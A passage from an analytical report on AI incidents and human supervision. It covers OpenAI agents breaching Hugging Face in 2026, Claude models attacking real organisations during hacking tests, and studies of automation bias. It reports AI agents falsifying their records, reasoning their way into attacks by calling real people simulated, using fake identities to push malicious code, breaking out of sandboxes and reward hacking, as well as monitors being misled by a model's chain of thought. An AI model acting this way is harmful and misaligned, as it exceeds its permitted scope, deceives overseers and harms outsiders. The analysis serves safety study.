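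Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signals. The METR and Redwood inquiry could not have evaluated them because OpenAI's response was outside its scope. To its credit, OpenAI published the details itself and acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

OpenAI noticed the attack a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

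### Comparing the accounts

The investigators' report and OpenAI's both came out on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 91 and 37 pages. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had drawn on the investigators' findings, so its report is only partly independent support where the two agree.

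The investigators' and OpenAI's accounts differ on some facts. The investigators mention two working Hugging Face credentials found on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. OpenAI's number is probably more accurate because it had access to its own infrastructure and the investigators did not. The investigators also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI reported that no attempt it had seen affected the logs its graders and monitors used.

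Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. This also meant that Hugging Face, unlike the METR team, did not rely on a model that had taken part in the attack.

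*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July, gives a fuller timeline, which Willison (2026) calls extremely detailed. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside Hugging Face's systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day.

| Date | Actions Hugging Face reconstructed | Share of total |
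|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

The peak on 11 July matches the one in the investigators' data, but the two accounts differ on how many agents were attacking. The timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) took this to mean two agents, one for each model. The transcripts show about 700, working from separate sandboxes and sometimes getting in each other's way. Hugging Face's logs recorded what happened to its servers, but only the transcripts could show how many agents were involved and what they were looking for.

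Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the timeline, so Hugging Face's first disclosure is the more independent check. Hugging Face wrote it four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, and the disclosure already described many thousands of automated actions over a single weekend.

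## Claude models' attacks on real targets during tests, 2026

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked three real organisations during hacking tests. It later found a fourth case. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people in one of AISI's tests.

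Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains how the models reached the internet. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. AISI allowed access on purpose. In both cases, the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises with their hacking filters switched off.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed the attack. In August, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, it reported on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity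 incidents* (2026).

The same outside company, Irregular, had built all four exercises. The prompts did not say which systems were in scope.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work. | It broke into an outsider's system and read one person's personal information. | It used up its budget. |
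| Claude Opus 4.7 | The model could not find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional target. | It copied the real company's user records and deleted an account. | It lost access. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model found a way onto the real internet early in the exercise. | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that let the model into a security company's database. | PyPI removed the package after about an hour, and the session later timed out. |
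| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. | It broke into unrelated systems with neighbouring network addresses. | It recognised a real company's name and stopped. |

Opus 4.7's mistake was unusual because the model recognised that the company was real. It wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but treated them as part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise's network. Anthropic later paused the transcript at various points and asked the model about its target. The model said the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to act 75% of the time. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

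The Opus 4.6 incident worried Anthropic least, partly because the model tried to abandon the task eight times.

### Why Anthropic revised its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so it thought they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. The models' chains of thought often described the internet as a simulation, which seemed to support this explanation.

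By September, Anthropic had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It still thought that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, so the operational failure remained part of the explanation. But it added two failures of alignment:

- **Biased reasoning** means selectively interpreting evidence in ways that favour justifying the model's actions.
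- **Recklessness** means a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm.

Opus 4.7 recklessly attacked a company it knew was real without checking whether it had permission. Mythos 5 was also reckless, and it misjudged what was real. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. This resembles the scenario fulfilment that Fogarty's medical advisers diagnosed aboard the Vincennes.

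To measure the bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the transcript in isolation and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real, attributed 72% to the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest.

That gap probably overstates the bias. The copies did not see the rest of the transcript, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. Seeing it would have made even a careful reader slower to conclude that a system was real. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether a system was real, whereas the original model could pass over the question.

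Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read (27% compared with 13%).

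Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of them the tools detected an internal signal that the environment was real. The tools can produce made-up explanations, so Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

The July report described it as somewhat encouraging that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it recognised that its target was a real company. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

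### How resampling works

Anthropic made these re-runs by resampling, which does not rely on the model's own account of why it acted. The steps were:

1. The researchers choose a point in the transcript, usually just before a harmful action.
2. They copy the transcript up to that point and edit the evidence in it, for example by adding a sign that a website is real. They keep an unedited copy for comparison.
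3. They run the model many times from each copy. In longer re-runs, another AI model invents a reply to each action, so nothing reaches the real internet.
4. An AI grader reads each continuation and records whether the model took the harmful action.
5. The researchers compare the rates for the edited and unedited copies.

| Model and moment | Edit | Runs in which the model acted against outside systems |
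|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the package | None | About 45% |
| | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route, but 22% looked for a simulated way to publish |
| Opus 4.7, after finding the real company | None | 69% |
| | A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
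| | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, almost all only reading data |
| | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Stronger signs of a real target raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model was just as likely to go ahead. It often continued after recognising that the target might be real, so misclassification cannot fully explain its behaviour. Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, and only being told that it lacked permission made a difference.

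Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of runs when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. An operator who states the scope only once, at the start of a run lasting many hours, may therefore get much less protection than expected.

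After Anthropic edited the internal research model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment failed, the model quit in every re-run within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had looked for a way to quit and found it broken, but Anthropic has not tested whether a working one would have prevented that attack.

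One limit of resampling is that the edited transcripts still contain the model's earlier misconduct, which the model may just be continuing. The invented replies can also be unrealistic, and Anthropic could not check every grader's decision by hand. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

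| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried the permitted methods first, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When those failed, it concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub, a website where developers share code, and searched there for related projects. It chose a project run by a real developer who had nothing to do with the test.

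The agent submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. After an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

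Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". AISI's researchers later asked it and other models whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. The most common was that the project was a planted target because it contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 also argued that the project suited the exercise's theme, although it had found the project by searching for that theme.

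All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 also made invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. AISI considers this evidence of motivated reasoning, its term for what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. AISI's argument is persuasive, although researchers who know the right answer may be quicker to notice bad arguments for the wrong one.

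AISI's choices contributed to the agents' behaviour. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and it had not told them to avoid deceiving people. Some prompts were also faulty because they put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with such a prompt, the model tried to attack the forbidden network. The faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

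The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and shut down every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the activity sooner.

### Sixteen edits and an instruction not to attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used resampling in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* to find out how much evidence would stop the attack on the maintainer. When an agent's transcript grows too long to process, its software automatically writes a summary for the agent to work from, a step called compaction. The researchers edited this summary.

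The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, using a simulator in place of the internet.

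Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the model may not have sent malicious code each time.

They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs.

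| Contents of the summary | Runs in which the attack continued | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 (100%) | 86% to 100% |
| 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 (12%) | 3% to 31% |

The instruction had a large effect, while the 16 clarifications had none. This is useful to anyone writing prompts, but a failure rate of around 12% is much too high for an instruction to be the only safeguard. Operators would usually put such an instruction in the main prompt rather than in a summary, and the experiment does not show whether it would work better there.

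This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's, in which a single line saying that a system was real stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. The results may differ because of where the evidence appeared. Anthropic put its line in the last thing the model read before acting, while AISI's clarifications were in a long summary of an attack already under way. Anthropic's finding about recent reminders supports this explanation, but nobody has tested it on AISI's transcript.

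Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A model's correct answer to a safety question is therefore weak evidence of what it will do during a long task.

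### How often other models behave this way

AISI also built a broader test, which it first described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It contains 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

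| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

A low score can have causes other than restraint. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies might succeed more often. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because most of its runs hit the transcript length limit before the test ended.

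Anthropic built its own simulation, an exercise whose only solution lay outside its stated scope. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

Mythos 5.1's rate was about 100 times higher in Anthropic's test than in AISI's. Anthropic counted a wider range of conduct, including faking an identity or deceiving someone, and the AI model running its test tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure is an estimate of how often these models would attack an outsider in ordinary use. The models' rankings were more consistent across the two tests, and Mythos 5 was clearly the worst in both.

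Anthropic also gave models programming tasks that they could not finish without breaking out of their sandbox. Its chart shows that Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried to break out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. The accompanying text nevertheless singles out Mythos 5.

### Better training or awareness of the test

The newer Claude models' lower rates could mean that Anthropic's training has improved, or that the models behave well because they recognise a test.

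Anthropic cautiously favours the first explanation. It scored models from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Opus 5's average had been about 4.4 early in its training, so something later in training probably lowered it. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training tasks lowered the score.

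AISI's results make the second explanation hard to dismiss. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think this suspicion generally leads a model not to attack. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from greater awareness of being tested.

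A model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated can instead raise the measured rate of attacks, because the model may think no one will be hurt. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Their rates of about 30% could therefore be higher than their rates against real targets. GPT-6 Astra's 32% in AISI's test is also hard to interpret, because the model wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

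Replaying the real incidents partly avoids this problem, because those transcripts contain genuine evidence from the internet. When Anthropic placed each model at the moment Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 about 23%. But Opus 5 almost never declined when placed at the moment the internal research model began breaking into its neighbours. These replays lasted a single turn and started from another model's actions, so they are limited evidence that training has improved.

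Both explanations may be partly true. Until researchers can separate them, a low rate in a test the model recognises is not good evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### The search for a root cause

Anthropic searched its models' training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It did find mild forms of such reasoning, such as a model noting a rule and then concluding that automatic checks would not catch a violation. An AI classifier flagged this kind of reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. The rate should have risen if training had been directly rewarding the habit.

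In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 used the excuse that its surroundings were not real. Only 0.5% of the flagged episodes involved this excuse, or about one or two in every 10,000 training episodes. It is a weak lead, although Anthropic does not know how closely the mild forms are related to the severe one.

AISI suspects that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supports it. Its researchers call their evidence indirect because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic similarly thinks the main cause of the attempts to break out of sandboxes is probably reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its training tasks to earn a reward.

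### Monitoring and containment

Biased reasoning can also mislead the AI systems that check a model's work. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's repeated claims that everything was simulated had led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

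Hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor can also cause the monitor to miss attacks. The monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about.

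Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the company has since added a faulty exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each test, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

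## Human supervision: over-reliance, short decision times and unclear authority

Most of the organisations in these cases counted on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Some of those people failed for reasons other than over-reliance. The 737 MAX pilots, for example, fought MCAS for minutes. Training supervisors to be sceptical does little for someone who has ten seconds to act or no second source to check.

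### Experiments on automation bias

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) calls it the first direct comparison of the two. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail.

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong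 instructions.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | Missed 2.44 (41%) | Missed 0.18 (3%) |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | Followed it on 3.92 (65%) | No aid to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

The aid improved the students' overall score, even though they did much worse when it failed. If its effect on each type of event stayed the same, the aid would lower the overall score once it failed on more than about one event in five. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in a real cockpit one wrong instruction could matter more than many missed gauges.

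The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professionals make similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulator trials in which nearly all pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they had five other indicators to check. They later said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Some of the Vincennes crew may have done the same.

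Language models produce a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of AI training. All could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% and the others 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Both groups had sound suggestions for the other three cases, so the difference on the cases with flawed suggestions was probably nearer 28 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT helps doctors overall.

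Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people rely on a chatbot for reasoning puzzles. People who consulted it scored 25 points above the baseline when it was right and 15 points below when it was wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In an experiment with 359 people, chatbot users followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time (Futurism, *Just Giving Up*).

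In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimating cell percentages in tissue images abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. They seem to have done better, although the 7% is not comparable with the 79.8% because the 560 include assessments on which the AI was right. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

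Skitka tested some obvious remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction reduced errors. Teaching students about automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The result for second crew members casts some doubt on the value of the second operator whom Uber removed from its cars. However, the second student was also doing multiplication problems, and someone who only had to watch might have caught more.

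### The tasks that automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why supervising a machine can be harder than doing the work. Designers often regard people as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. This leaves people with the tasks the designers could not automate, and with watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

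People are poor at watching for rare events. To take over from an automated system, an operator needs skills that fade without practice and a current understanding of the situation, which a passive observer may not have. The operator needs those skills most when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that a highly reliable system may need the most investment in training, because its operators get so little practice.

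Hawley reached a similar view after decades of work on Patriot. He writes that simulators can help, but that it is difficult to train supervisors for the extreme situations in which they are most needed. He considers reliable human supervision of a complex automated system to be in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation."

Bainbridge's argument fits the 737 MAX well, because the pilots suddenly faced a combination of alarms they had not practised handling. It fits the Uber case only in part, because braking for a pedestrian is an ordinary skill and Vasquez's failure was in not watching the road. It explains little about the Vincennes, whose crew were still identifying aircraft themselves. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and similar systems, but her argument plausibly extends to programmers. Someone who lets an AI agent write most of a program may gradually lose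 the knowledge needed to judge the agent's next proposed action.

### Three failures of supervision

Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make errors when using computer support, and that training and new procedures do not address every cause. At least three failures need to be distinguished: supervisors may trust a wrong output when they have better evidence, may not be watching, or may lack the time or information to disagree.

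| Case | Trusted a wrong output | Was not watching | Lacked time or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No. The computer had the right altitude. | Partly. An officer did not check his own console. | Partly. The large screens did not show altitude. |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Yes | No | Yes. The crew had about a minute and little outside information. |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Yes | No | Yes. The director had only seconds to abort. |
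| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | No | No | Yes. Several alarms competed for attention. |
| Uber, 2018 | No | Yes | No. An attentive driver could have stopped. |
| Cruise, 2023 | No | No | Yes. The car moved again almost at once. |
| Waymo and the Austin school bus, January 2026 | No. The car relied on a person's wrong answer. | Not established | Not established |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes. The watch did not know that its equipment was faulty. |
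| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | No | Yes, during the attack | Partly. Staff had missed the significance of earlier warnings. |
| Claude models, 2026 | Partly. An AI monitor later accepted a model's claim that its targets were simulated. | Yes. Nobody was checking each action. | Not established |

The Vincennes differs from the other cases because more trust in the computer would have helped its crew. Efforts to reduce automation bias could therefore have made their problem worse.

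In several of these cases, an organisation decided to make a person the safeguard without establishing that the person could do the job. The Army, Boeing and Uber all did this in different ways. No single psychological mechanism explains all the cases.

### Permission, checking and the power to stop

Even an alert and well-informed supervisor needs authority, which consists of permission to act, responsibility for checking and the power to stop. An organisation can split these among different people or fail to assign one of them to anyone.

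In Hawley's account, the F/A-18 was shot down because an order to prepare the launchers also allowed the system to fire. On the Vincennes, responsibility for checking the altitude reports had passed to a man who was not fully qualified for it. The Gettysburg's commanders had the power to stop an engagement but recognised the danger too late to use it.

Vague rules can hide gaps in human supervision. Hawley writes that air and missile defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but that nobody has clearly defined the requirement. In his experience, officials consider it met by little more than a "warm body" at the control station. That person may have formal authority to approve a shot but be unable to check it.

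### Knight Capital, 2012

All three parts of authority were weak at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software traded by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The account below comes from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

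Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, the firm installed new software that reused the setting once used to switch on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new software to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight did not require anyone to do so.

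At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. The SEC concluded that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. It did not say how many similar emails staff received on a normal day, which would help show how easy these were to miss.

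When the market opened, the eighth server started running Power Peg, which could not detect when an order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Senior staff soon saw large holdings build up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring tool did not show the limit, raise an alarm or block orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff could not quickly tell where the holdings were coming from.

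They tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

| Part of authority | What was missing at Knight |
|---|---|
| Permission to act | No automatic control stopped the router when it exceeded the firm's financial limits. |
| Responsibility for checking | Nobody had to review the installation or act on the emails. |
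| Power to stop | Technical staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. |

Knight's senior staff saw the unusual holdings at the opening and nobody was deferring to the router's judgement, so this was not automation bias. The trading cost Knight about $10 million a minute on average, so the firm would have saved a great deal of money by disconnecting the router before looking for the fault. OpenAI showed a similar weakness in June 2026, when its staff let a test continue after a monitoring alert.

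Knight paid $12 million in a settlement that the SEC announced in October 2013. The firm had lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011 when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic published the figure to support replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

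A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. Anthropic ran a more informative experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring.

| Who reviewed the command | Dangerous commands stopped | Share of 1,053 |
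|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| Both together | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that testers stopped only six commands that the check allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

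The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also did not report how many safe commands the check blocked, and people would be more likely to switch off a check that stops too much work.

Under this report's transfer test, the lesson about over-reliance by a human approver applies to AI agents, because the weakness is in the person and does not depend on anything an agent lacks. Anthropic observed people approving dangerous requests from an agent, though this was in an experiment, not an incident. The inquiries into the 2026 attacks could not have found this failure, because nobody was approving each of the agents' actions.

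Evidence about the cause is mixed. Skitka's comparison shows that an automated aid can make people miss more events. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that repetition makes people less attentive. But Anthropic does not say that it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Automation bias among approvers is therefore a well-supported risk, though nobody has yet shown that it caused a major agent incident.

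A programmer approving an agent's requests is not under combat stress and can usually take time to answer, unlike a crew facing an incoming missile. Approvers feel pressure mainly because they get many requests and want to get on with the work, and designers can reduce that pressure.

Users can also stop supervising an agent in a way that a Patriot crew could not. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which control the computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

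### The Army's and Navy's approaches

Organisations can influence how much people trust similar machines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can leave identification to people, identify tracks automatically, or fire unless somebody intervenes.

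The Army's official guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and its training encouraged crews to trust the system. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft and taught them that their equipment could fail. CSET concludes that these policies shaped automation bias, but that neither approach prevented accidents.

The comparison is useful but has weaknesses. CSET says Aegis identified Iran Air 655 as a civilian aircraft, but according to the Navy's inquiry, the crew had to make that judgement. CSET's main evidence for the Navy's training is a manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown. That manual also told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if they had little time and could not get a correct identification reply, so teaching people to doubt their equipment does not necessarily make them slower to fire.

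CSET also notes that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so an Army operator had to confirm the shot. These operators had been trained to agree with the system.

### When a human approver is worth having

The case for keeping a human approver is that a person may have information the software lacks. A user may know that a database belongs to a customer, or that a colleague is still using a server. People can also notice deception that an AI monitor misses. When Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real project during AISI's test, an outside developer recognised the danger.

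Approval works best when decisions are few and important, and the approver has enough time and has evidence from a source other than the agent. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its individual permission requests. Many users may reject plans because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that people examine plans more closely. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

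Rejecting an AI's output also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. Rewards and feedback can help too. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a small payment and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, though they still accepted most of it (PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds*).

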